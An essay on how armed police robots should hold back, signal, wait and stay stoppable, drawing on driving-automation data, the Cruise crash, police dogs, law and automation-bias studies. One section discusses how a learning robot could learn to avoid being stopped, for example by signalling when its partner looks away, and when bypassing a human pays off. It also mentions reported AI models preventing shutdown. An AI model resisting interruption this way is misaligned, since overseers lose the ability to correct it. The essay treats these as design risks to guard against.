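Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver doesn't. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and US government bodies, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49.1%. The reduction rose from 44% to 53% as the technology improved.

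The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%. The researchers knew which cars had the systems but not whether drivers had left them switched on, so these figures probably understate how well the systems work when active. Still, a department shouldn't assume software that reliably stops for cars will do as well with people.

Emergency braking also triggers by mistake. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Daimler trucks that may brake suddenly with nothing in front of them. NHTSA was still investigating in April 2026, when it sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers similar complaints about two Honda models.

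"Phantom braking" in Teslas is a slightly different problem, because it happens under cruise control or Tesla's driver-assistance software, not through the emergency braking system. NHTSA closed its investigation of phantom braking in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

| Vehicles | Number on the road (estimated) | Vehicles with reports | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
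| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

These reports may relate to the fault but are not confirmed cases, and media coverage seems to have prompted some of the Tesla complaints. In another investigation, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be linked to false braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords.

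The number of wrong triggers is a poor measure of the harm they do. About one Tesla in 27 had a report of false braking, compared with one Daimler truck in 720, but only the trucks had crashes. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator. One of the Daimler reports involved a death, although the company said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

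Designers can also reduce wrong triggers without giving up the system. Some of the same Daimler models had a different emergency brake, Wabco's OnGuard, which drew significantly fewer claims. Tesla updated its software in early 2022, and phantom-braking complaints about its cars fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. But these figures don't show whether either system became more likely to miss a real hazard, which a department would need to know before copying the approach.

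A carmaker can let an emergency brake act on fairly weak evidence because a needless slowdown rarely hurts anyone, whereas a missed hazard may kill. Under the threshold formula, a police robot could likewise sound a warning or call for help on weak evidence. The formula doesn't support using a Taser as readily, because the person shocked can't cancel the mistake the way a driver can by pressing a pedal.

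### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

A system that stops itself also needs a safe state to stop in, and designers can get this wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The taxi's software stopped recognizing the woman as a pedestrian, but it still detected something in the road and braked in case the object was a person. This was a better response to uncertainty than Uber's, but the taxi braked too late. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

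The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and, according to NHTSA's recall notice, tried to pull over instead of staying put. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It then stopped because it detected a problem with its own movement, not because it had detected her. Had it not detected that problem, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

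Pulling over was meant to put the taxi into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option available. Leaving the road is sensible after many breakdowns. People had also criticized Cruise when its stalled taxis blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

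A short wait might have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman recommends that an automated car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

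Staying still can also do harm. The taxi stopped with a tyre on the woman's leg. Emergency crews still asked Cruise's staff to keep it there until they could free her, because people on the scene could judge the next movement better than the car could. But if the taxi had stopped on a railway crossing, staying still might have killed her.

A police robot will face similar choices, often just after using force. Suppose it shocks the man in the kitchen and he falls against its wheels. If its safe state is to back away to the front door, it may drag him by the Taser's wires or roll over the woman behind it. If it cuts the current and stays put, it might block the doorway, but the officer can move the robot.

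### What police dogs have in common with a robot

Police dogs are non-human agents that can already decide for themselves to hurt someone. A handler releases the dog, but the dog finds the person and may bite before the handler catches up. By some estimates, police dog bites send about 3,600 people a year to American emergency rooms, and an unknown number die (Undark, 2023). The same article reports that Salt Lake City stopped using dogs against suspects in August 2020.

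Trainers of police dogs use two main methods. A "bite and hold" dog bites the person and does not let go until its handler calls it off or removes it by force (National Police Accountability Project, 2024). The Police Executive Research Forum's *Guidance on Policies and Practices for Patrol Canines* (2020) also discusses "bark and hold", in which the dog corners the person and barks, and should bite only if the person attacks or tries to escape.

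Bark and hold resembles an inaction default, but it may not cause fewer bites, because it leaves more of the decision to the dog. A frightened man may shift his weight or lift his hands to protect his face, and the dog has to judge whether he is attacking.

Handlers may also release a bark-and-hold dog more often because they expect it only to bark. In an invented example, a handler sends a bite-and-hold dog after 20 people and it bites all of them, but she would send a bark-and-hold dog after 100 people and it would bite 25. The bark-and-hold dog would bite a much smaller share of people but more people in total. A fair comparison would therefore count both bites per release and total bites, on similar kinds of calls.

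Common beliefs about police dogs are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Police Chief Magazine's *All Bark and No Empirical Bite* describes a study whose findings contradict beliefs on both sides of the debate. Supporters have long claimed that dogs deter crime and protect officers, while critics have claimed that they cause undue injuries and perpetuate racial disparities. The study covers dog units in general, so it doesn't show which training method leads to fewer bites. Even a study that did show this for dogs wouldn't give a figure for robots.

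The rules for handlers carry over better. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's model policy counts using a dog to search for and apprehend someone as a use of force. Before commanding a bite, the handler must determine that every option short of force has failed and that the person is likely to seriously harm someone. The policy also warns that a dog's mere presence can make a tense situation worse. A department could likewise count sending an armed robot into a room as a use of force, which an officer would have to justify even if the robot never fired.

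Under bite and hold, a dog that has bitten someone also keeps using force until a person intervenes, and a robot's designers should avoid this. The robot should need new evidence for each further shock, because a man who met the criteria a moment ago may now be lying on the floor. Pain may make him thrash about, and the robot shouldn't count this as resistance.

In other ways, a dog is a poor model for a robot. A dog may be too excited to obey, while a working stop control can cut a Taser's power at once. Investigators can also inspect a robot's logs and replay the same scene to its software, which they can't do with a dog. But a software fault can affect a whole fleet of robots, unlike one dog's bad habits.

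### What the robot should do when it holds back

A robot that doesn't use force still has to do something. Each of its main options can help in one situation and cause harm in another.

| Response | When it helps | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The robot's presence is frightening or provoking someone | It leaves a victim alone, or runs into someone it hasn't detected |
| Stay still and record | It can't tell what is happening, or moving could hurt someone | It blocks an exit, or films an attack without helping |
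| Warn | A person might stop if he understood the order | He is deaf or confused, or the noise makes him more agitated |
| Shield a person | It can get between an attacker and a victim without hitting either | It traps the victim or knocks someone over |
| Call an officer | It needs human judgement or physical help | The officer arrives too late |

The robot can combine some of these. It could call an officer, keep recording and tell the man to put the object down, all without moving. If it later became more certain of an attack, it could roll between him and the woman.

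Shielding is the most useful of these responses during an attack, but it is the closest to using force. A heavy robot can break someone's foot or pin them against a cupboard, so the department should set separate criteria for shielding and limit the robot's speed. These criteria could be less strict than those for the Taser if the robot moves slowly enough for people to step aside.

If the robot's cameras or classifier may have failed, its safe state should depend on them as little as possible. The Cruise taxi instead started a manoeuvre that was safe only if it had identified the collision correctly. A wheeled robot on level ground can stop and call for help without having to identify whether the man has a phone or a knife. A drone can't switch off its motors above people, so it would need a clear place to land and enough working sensors to find one.

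No single safe state suits every failure. A robot that loses contact with its partner might warn people, disable its weapon and stay where it is, but one whose battery is on fire should move away from people. A department should therefore test each response in the situations where the robot is meant to use it, with people on the floor, behind the robot and in the doorway.

### Who bears the risk when a robot waits

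The main moral argument for a strict inaction default is that a robot has no life to protect, so it can take risks that an officer shouldn't have to take. It can let someone hit it while it gathers better evidence. A department could reasonably accept a large repair bill to prevent one wrongful shock.

This argument is convincing when only the robot is in danger, but in the kitchen the woman may be in danger too. An officer who waits can share some of her risk by stepping between her and the man. The robot loses nothing that matters by waiting, but the woman could die, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts that risk.

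A defender of the default could reply that the robot hasn't made her worse off, since she would have faced the same attack without it. That depends on whom the department would otherwise have sent. An officer who accompanies the robot can still protect her, but if the department sent the robot instead of an officer, its inaction deprives her of help she would otherwise have had.

Many philosophers also think that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a similar harm. On this view, a wrongful shock should count for more than an equally serious injury that the robot failed to prevent, because the department inflicts the shock, while an attacker inflicts the injury. But the difference is probably smaller for police than for a passer-by, because protecting people is part of their job. Even someone who counted the wrongful shock as twice as bad should want the robot to use its Taser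 if that would almost certainly stop a killing.

American constitutional law treats wrongful force and failure to protect differently. A man who suffers an unreasonable shock can bring a Fourth Amendment claim. But in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require officials to protect people from private violence. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), it rejected a mother's claim that police had violated her constitutional rights by failing to enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had killed their three daughters.

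So the woman in the kitchen would probably have no constitutional claim merely because the robot failed to defend her. Her claim might be stronger if the robot had made the danger worse, for instance by blocking her way out, because many lower courts recognize an exception for dangers that officials create. State law might also help her.

European human rights law gives more weight to a failure to act. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. A European police force that sent a robot to such a call might have to explain why it hadn't also sent someone who could intervene.

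The American rules give a department a reason to make the default stricter than victims would want, because wrongful shocks are more likely to lead to lawsuits than failures to fire when the robot should have. If the department recorded only the times the robot fired, it could also overlook injuries the robot might have prevented. To judge the default fairly, the department would have to review encounters in which the robot did not fire and someone got hurt, and ask whether an officer in the robot's place would have stopped the attack.

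## Designing the human partner's power to interrupt

If the robot in the kitchen has wrongly counted every criterion as met, only the officer can still stop it from shocking the man with the phone. If she says nothing, a robot that needs her consent will not shock him, but one that she can only veto will.

| The partner's situation | Robot that needs consent | Robot subject only to veto |
|---|---|---|
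| She spots the mistake and responds in time | Holds back | Holds back |
| She is looking elsewhere | Holds back | Fires |
| She can't make up her mind | Holds back | Fires |
| She loses contact with the robot | Holds back | Fires, unless it disarms itself |
| She makes the same mistake as the robot | Fires | Fires |

Requiring the officer's consent prevents more mistaken uses of the weapon than giving the officer a veto. But if the man really has a knife and the officer is looking elsewhere, only a robot that acts unless the officer vetoes it will defend the woman on the floor.

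Militaries call this kind of veto "command by negation". *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes it as an arrangement in which a person monitors a weapon's targeting and can override it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that new American targeting doctrine foresees a move in this direction, from humans initiating each action to AI doing so while a human monitors it. The main reason the doctrine gives is the speed of future warfare. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

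The Policing Project wants human operators to decide how a police robot interacts with people, which is closer to consent. It would require "a reasonable degree of control" and says courts have probably not yet defined the phrase.

### From the first signal to the shot

To give its human partner a real chance to stop it, a robot should signal that it is about to fire, show her why, wait, and remain stoppable after it fires.

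The signal has to reach an officer who may be looking at the woman on the floor. Automated cars have a similar problem when their software reaches its limits and the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of such takeovers. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, although only a few studies compared them directly. A control that vibrated in the officer's hand would alert her without startling the man, while a spoken warning would alert them both and might lead him to put the phone down.

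The robot should give its human partner a reason for firing that she can check. A reported 92% probability of a threat gives her nothing to compare with what she sees. If a voice in her earpiece says "knife, right hand", she knows where to look and may notice that the object has a lit screen. Speech also lets her keep her eyes on the man instead of reading a display.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, similarly requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface should show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

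When the wait ends, the robot should check its criteria for firing again. If the man has dropped the object, the criteria are no longer met, and the robot should not fire even if the officer has stayed silent.

The officer's options after the shot depend on the weapon. A Taser fires two barbed darts and then sends a current through them, usually for five seconds. A stop control can cut the current but can't recall the darts. If the officer stops the current after 2.25 seconds, she spares the man a little over half of the shock. But his muscles lock almost immediately, so he may already have fallen and hit his head on the worktop. Shorter bursts would reduce the shock he gets if she doesn't react.

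Pepper spray is harder to undo. The robot can close the nozzle, but the irritant is already in the man's eyes. A rubber bullet or a pepper ball can't be stopped once it leaves the barrel. For these weapons, the wait before firing is the partner's only chance to interrupt, so a designer should either make it longer or require consent.

### How long the robot should wait

A veto works only if the partner can use it before the wait runs out:

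signal delay + noticing + judging + pressing < waiting period

The signal delay includes the time the robot's warning takes to reach the human partner and the time her stop command takes to reach the robot and disarm it. Engineers can measure both on a bench, but the time she needs to respond is harder to predict.

The driving studies give a rough idea of how quickly people can take over control. Their 520 average takeover times, from 4,556 participants, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In the most urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

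A robot that waited only for the average response would often fire before its partner could stop it. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median, because a few people responded very slowly. If individual response times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, we can estimate from that gap how long the slower people take. The last column of the table adds an invented signal delay of 0.3 seconds.

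| Share of responses in time | Response time | Waiting period needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 80% | 3.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 95% | 4.4 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| 99% | 6.1 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

These waits are probably too short even for drivers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the studies left out drivers who never responded, and accidents depend on the slowest responses, such as a sleeping driver's.

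Police partners also differ from drivers in ways that could make them faster or slower. A driver may have to put something down and get her hands and feet back to the controls, while an officer could keep her thumb on a button. But the officer first has to decide whether the robot is wrong, while a driver who gets a takeover request can assume that she needs to act. If the officer pressed the button every time, she would also block force that someone needed.

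The participants had advantages that an officer may lack. Nearly all were in simulators, and many took over more than once, responding about one second faster the second time. A robot with the stricter gate in the earlier example would try to fire only 180 times in 100,000 encounters, so its partner would get little practice unless the department ran drills. Drivers holding a device took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond, and an officer may be holding a torch or a radio.

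Researchers also disagree about whether urgency speeds up responses. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links urgent requests to takeover times 36.7% longer. The two reviews may define urgency differently. Until this is settled, a designer shouldn't assume that danger will make the partner respond faster. The second review also links faster takeovers to rougher driving and a moderate increase in crashes. A rushed officer might likewise press the button in time but for the wrong reason.

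Lengthening the wait has diminishing returns, partly because people use the extra time. Drivers who were given more time to take over did so 1.35 seconds later on average. And if the man has a knife, he may stab the woman during the wait.

Speed is also only half of what the partner needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that she recognizes 60% of wrong triggers and reacts in time in 80% of those. She then stops

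0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

or 48 of every 100 wrong triggers, and 52 remain. If a longer wait raised the second figure to 95%, she would stop 57 and 43 would remain. With unlimited time, 40 would still remain, unless the time also helped her recognize more of them. How often real partners recognize a machine's mistakes is a matter for experiments.

The same figures also serve to compare veto with consent. The robot with the stricter gate produced 100 wrong triggers and 80 right ones. Suppose the partner never objects to justified force, answers within the waiting period 80% of the time, and approves every wrong trigger she fails to recognize as wrong. Suppose also that a request for consent expires when the waiting period ends.

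| | Veto | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong triggers that end in a shock | 52 | 32 |
| Right triggers that end in a shock | 80 | 64 |

Under consent, the 40 mistakes she doesn't recognize lead to only 32 shocks, because she answers too late in the other eight cases. Her late answers also block 16 justified shocks. Since consent prevents 20 more wrongful shocks, it is the better choice unless missing a justified shock does more than 1.25 times as much harm as delivering a wrongful one.

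### Emergency stops, hold-to-run controls and overrides

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop control to work at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. The button stays in after someone presses it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A police robot's stop control should work the same way, and after a stop the robot should need a new decision from its human partner before it can fire again.

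Engineers also distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and slowing the machine under control first. An armed robot may need both. Its stop control should disable the Taser immediately but bring the wheels to a controlled halt, leaving the robot in whatever safe state the designers have chosen.

Under the standard, an emergency stop may supplement guards and other protective measures but not replace them. A department would ignore this principle if it used the partner's stop control to justify looser force criteria.

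With a hold-to-run control, the machine runs only while someone keeps hold of the control. People who program industrial robots at close range often use a version with three positions. A light grip lets the robot's arm move, while letting go or squeezing hard stops it, because a startled person may do either.

If the robot's Taser worked only while the officer held such a grip, it would be disarmed whenever she dropped the control or fell. This hold-to-run design is safer than an emergency stop, which needs someone to press it. But the robot would also be unable to defend her when an attacker had knocked her down, and she would have only one hand free while holding the grip. Her grip also doesn't show that she has judged this particular shock, because after an hour on patrol she might be holding the control from habit, without paying attention.

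Arkin and colleagues designed operator overrides for their military robots, which normally fire only if the ethical governor allows it. A single operator can immediately cancel the robot's permission to fire, without reading or explaining anything. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this is like a big red button that says "don't shoot".

Making the robot fire when the governor has refused takes much more effort. The robot shows the operator each rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to acknowledge them one by one. Two people must authorize the override, ideally the operator and a superior, and the robot notifies military lawyers. The researchers suggest it may be wise to leave out this override, so that human intervention could only make the robot hold its fire.

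A police robot should have the same asymmetry. If wrongly stopping the robot does less harm than a wrongful shock, stopping it should be easier than authorizing a shock. Permission to fire also needs stronger protection against hackers than the stop command does, because a forged stop could prevent justified force, while forged permission could let a hacker shock anyone in range.

It would be risky to copy the prototype's override, which reverses the governor's current decision, whatever it is. Suppose an officer overrides a permission to fire, and the governor then withdraws the permission by itself. The override would now reverse the withdrawal and allow the robot to fire. The two-person check should block this, but a simpler safeguard is to let the robot fire only if the governor permits it and nobody has pressed stop.

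### When the robot loses contact with its partner

If a wireless control sends only stop commands, the robot can't tell whether its partner is content to let it continue or the radio has failed.

Designers can handle a lost connection by making the control send a short signal repeatedly, for example ten times a second. If the robot misses three in a row, it disarms itself, so it becomes inactive within about 0.3 seconds of losing the connection. An attacker with a radio jammer could use this to disarm the robot, but without this safeguard, the same jammer would leave it armed and beyond anyone's control.

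The American military adopted a narrower rule in 2012. The original version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applied it to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, which attack only targets that a human has selected. If communications fail or deteriorate, such a weapon must not select and attack new targets by itself, but it may still attack a target that an authorized operator chose beforehand.

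This ensures that a weapon that needs consent still needs it if the connection is lost. But it would not be strict enough for the kitchen case. If the officer approved a shock and the connection then failed, the robot could still fire, even if she had since noticed the phone and was pressing stop. A police rule should also cancel any approval the robot hasn't yet acted on.

The 2023 version of the directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The ten-minute permission limited to one flat would restrict a police robot in much the same way.

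The directive also treats supervised weapons more strictly if they select people as targets. A supervised autonomous weapon can avoid a special review by senior officials if it defends a base, ship or vehicle against threats such as incoming missiles. One that selected human targets would need approval before development and again before use, even if its weapon was not lethal.

A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, so the military's requirements may have changed since. Either way, they don't bind police departments.

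### Legal duties to provide a stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people in charge must be able to disregard the system's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

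These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a later law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including several in law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

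An armed police robot may not count as high-risk. The Act's list of police uses covers software that assesses evidence or predicts reoffending, but it doesn't name robots that use force. An armed robot might still qualify because of another function, such as recognizing faces. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but that exemption doesn't cover ordinary policing.

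Even where Article 14 applies, a robot that humans can only veto could probably comply, because the article generally requires a way to interrupt a system, not a human decision before each action. It also sets no minimum waiting period, so a manufacturer might claim that a stop button and a half-second wait were enough. A court could answer that nobody can effectively oversee a robot in half a second, and drivers' response times would be good evidence for that.

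The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone may act on it, which is a form of consent. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate.

In the United States, the Policing Project proposes another kind of stop, in which robot vendors could disable a robot, or some of its features, if a police agency uses it illegally or breaks the terms of service. This could end a pattern of abuse across a department, but it would not help the man in the kitchen, because the vendor would learn about the shock only afterwards.

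### Why a learning robot might avoid being stopped

A stop control works only if the robot leaves it alone. A robot can learn from its rewards to resist interruption, even if nobody programs it to.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for bringing boxes in from outside, which its owner considers more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets no points. Going outside therefore averages only 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

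If developers reward a police robot for stopping attacks and let it keep learning on patrol, it misses a possible reward each time the officer working with it interrupts. It might gradually learn to signal its intention when she is looking away, or to approach suspects while she is in another room. It would still obey the stop control, but she would have fewer chances to use it in time.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, imposed from outside, rather than as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. One learning method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value by assuming the robot will choose the best available action next. Another, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if someone forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong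 prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

This is less reassuring for robots that run on large AI models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes fix them. It also describes a small test world with a button that disables the agent's interruption mechanism. Pressing the button leads to the highest reward, but a safely interruptible agent would ignore it.

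The proof also requires the robot to keep exploring while it learns, which constant interruptions could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop control fail some of the time at first and become fully reliable only as learning continues. No department could accept an unreliable stop control on a robot with a Taser. A department could instead let the robot learn only in simulation and freeze its software before the first patrol, much as Arkin's team kept its governor from learning in the field.

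Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take a different approach. Their robot tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. If *U* is the value of the action to the human, and *π*(*U*) is the probability that she allows it, then waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

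E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible.

Suppose the robot thinks that a shock has a 90% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 points of harm. Firing at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

points on average. If it waits for a partner who always judges correctly, she prevents the harm and allows the good, so waiting is worth 9 points. The robot then has a reason to keep its stop control working, because her decision tells it something it didn't know.

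A real partner makes mistakes. If she stops only 60% of the harmful shocks, waiting is still better as long as she wrongly stops fewer than a third of the helpful ones. But if the robot is 99% sure that the shock would do good, it does better to bypass her once she wrongly stops more than about 3% of the helpful ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which bypassing the person is sensible. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

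The same reasoning is dangerous in a police robot because its confidence may be badly wrong. In the earlier example, when the software on patrol reported a 90% probability that force was justified, it was right less than 1% of the time. The robot would have the strongest incentive to bypass its partner when it was most overconfident, which is when she would need to stop it.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. A designer would still have to estimate those statistics correctly. The game also assumes that the robot should serve the human's preferences. An angry officer might want to allow a shock that the law forbids, so the robot would need to follow its force criteria even if she approved the shock.

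The off-switch game treats an interruption as evidence that the robot's plan was bad, while Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if it would never be interrupted again. To keep that evidence without letting the robot learn to avoid its partner, a department could record each interruption, have people judge whether the officer was right, and use the labelled scenes to correct the software before a later patrol.

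Researchers have also reported tests in which AI models acted to prevent their own shutdown, so designers shouldn't rely on training alone. Designers can wire the stop control directly to the Taser's power supply, where the robot's software can't change it. They can also have a separate program enforce the wait, starting the count only once the officer's control confirms that the signal has arrived. Even then, the robot could learn to send that signal while the officer was busy helping the woman off the floor.

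## Whether human partners interrupt when they should

An officer with a working stop control and plenty of time may still let a mistaken shock go ahead because she trusts the robot's assessment. The comparison of veto and consent assumed that she would recognize 60% of its wrong triggers. That figure was invented and could be too high, as suggested by experiments in which people receive a machine's assessment of a threat.

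### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had.

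After each answer, a robot gave its own. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were theirs, but not that it would contradict them in half of the rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
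| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices to kill or withdraw that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, a talking humanoid changed people's answers 67.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. A department therefore couldn't expect to solve the problem by making its robot look less human.

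Changing an answer to match the robot's can be sensible. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the participant has only a 39% chance of being right and should switch to the robot's answer. The online participants rated the robot's ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, so many of them probably reasoned like this. But they had no evidence for those ratings, because nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right.

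A police department could give its officers that evidence. With the stricter gate in the earlier example, 100 of the robot's 180 triggers were wrong. An officer who knew this would have good reason to look again when she heard "knife, right hand" through her earpiece.

To stop a mistake, the partner has to judge the scene correctly and then hold to her judgement. The students were right 72% of the time at first and kept 42% of the answers that the robot contradicted, so a partner like them would catch about

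0.72 × 0.42 = 0.30

or 30% of the robot's mistakes. The same calculation gives 21% for the online participants. The true figures should be slightly higher, because people held on to right answers more often than to wrong ones. If a partner recognized 30% of wrong triggers and reacted in time to 80% of those, her veto would stop 24 of every 100, half as many as in the earlier example.

Police officers might do better than the participants, who lacked their training and experience. The officer in the kitchen can also look at the man's hand again, which participants couldn't do with the symbols once they had vanished. But the simulation wasn't especially stressful, and it made people answer in every round, whereas an officer with only a veto can stay silent.

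Participants were also more reluctant to switch towards killing than away from it. The modelled odds of reversing a first answer were a little over twice as high when that answer was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". An officer who is sure the man is harmless may therefore be harder to sway than the overall figures suggest.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

People deferred much less in a task that let them check the evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. In most rounds they could change their answer after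 seeing the advice.

They did so 23% of the time. This figure includes changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on advice, not how often the advice misled them.

Reliance on the AI varied with people's knowledge of the technology. Those with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore leave an officer more trusting of it than no introduction would, though the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

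Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

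Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, knew more about AI and correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, against 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people who choose West Point may differ in other ways.

Even the public's 18.2% is far below the rates at which people gave way to the robot in the drone simulation. The tasks differed in many respects, but one likely reason is that participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone operators had only a fading memory. If so, where the officer stands matters a great deal, because she can check the robot's claim from two metres away with a clear view of the man's hands, but mostly has to trust it from the hallway.

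### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the accidents to Army decisions made long before. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations poorly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. After the war, the Army was proud of the system and began to trust it. Hawley warned against this trust in 1992 but, by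 his own account, had no effect.

The conditions in 2003 made that trust dangerous. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, even a tiny rate of misidentification could produce as many false targets as real ones. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. MIT Technology Review reports that the board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, which never came.

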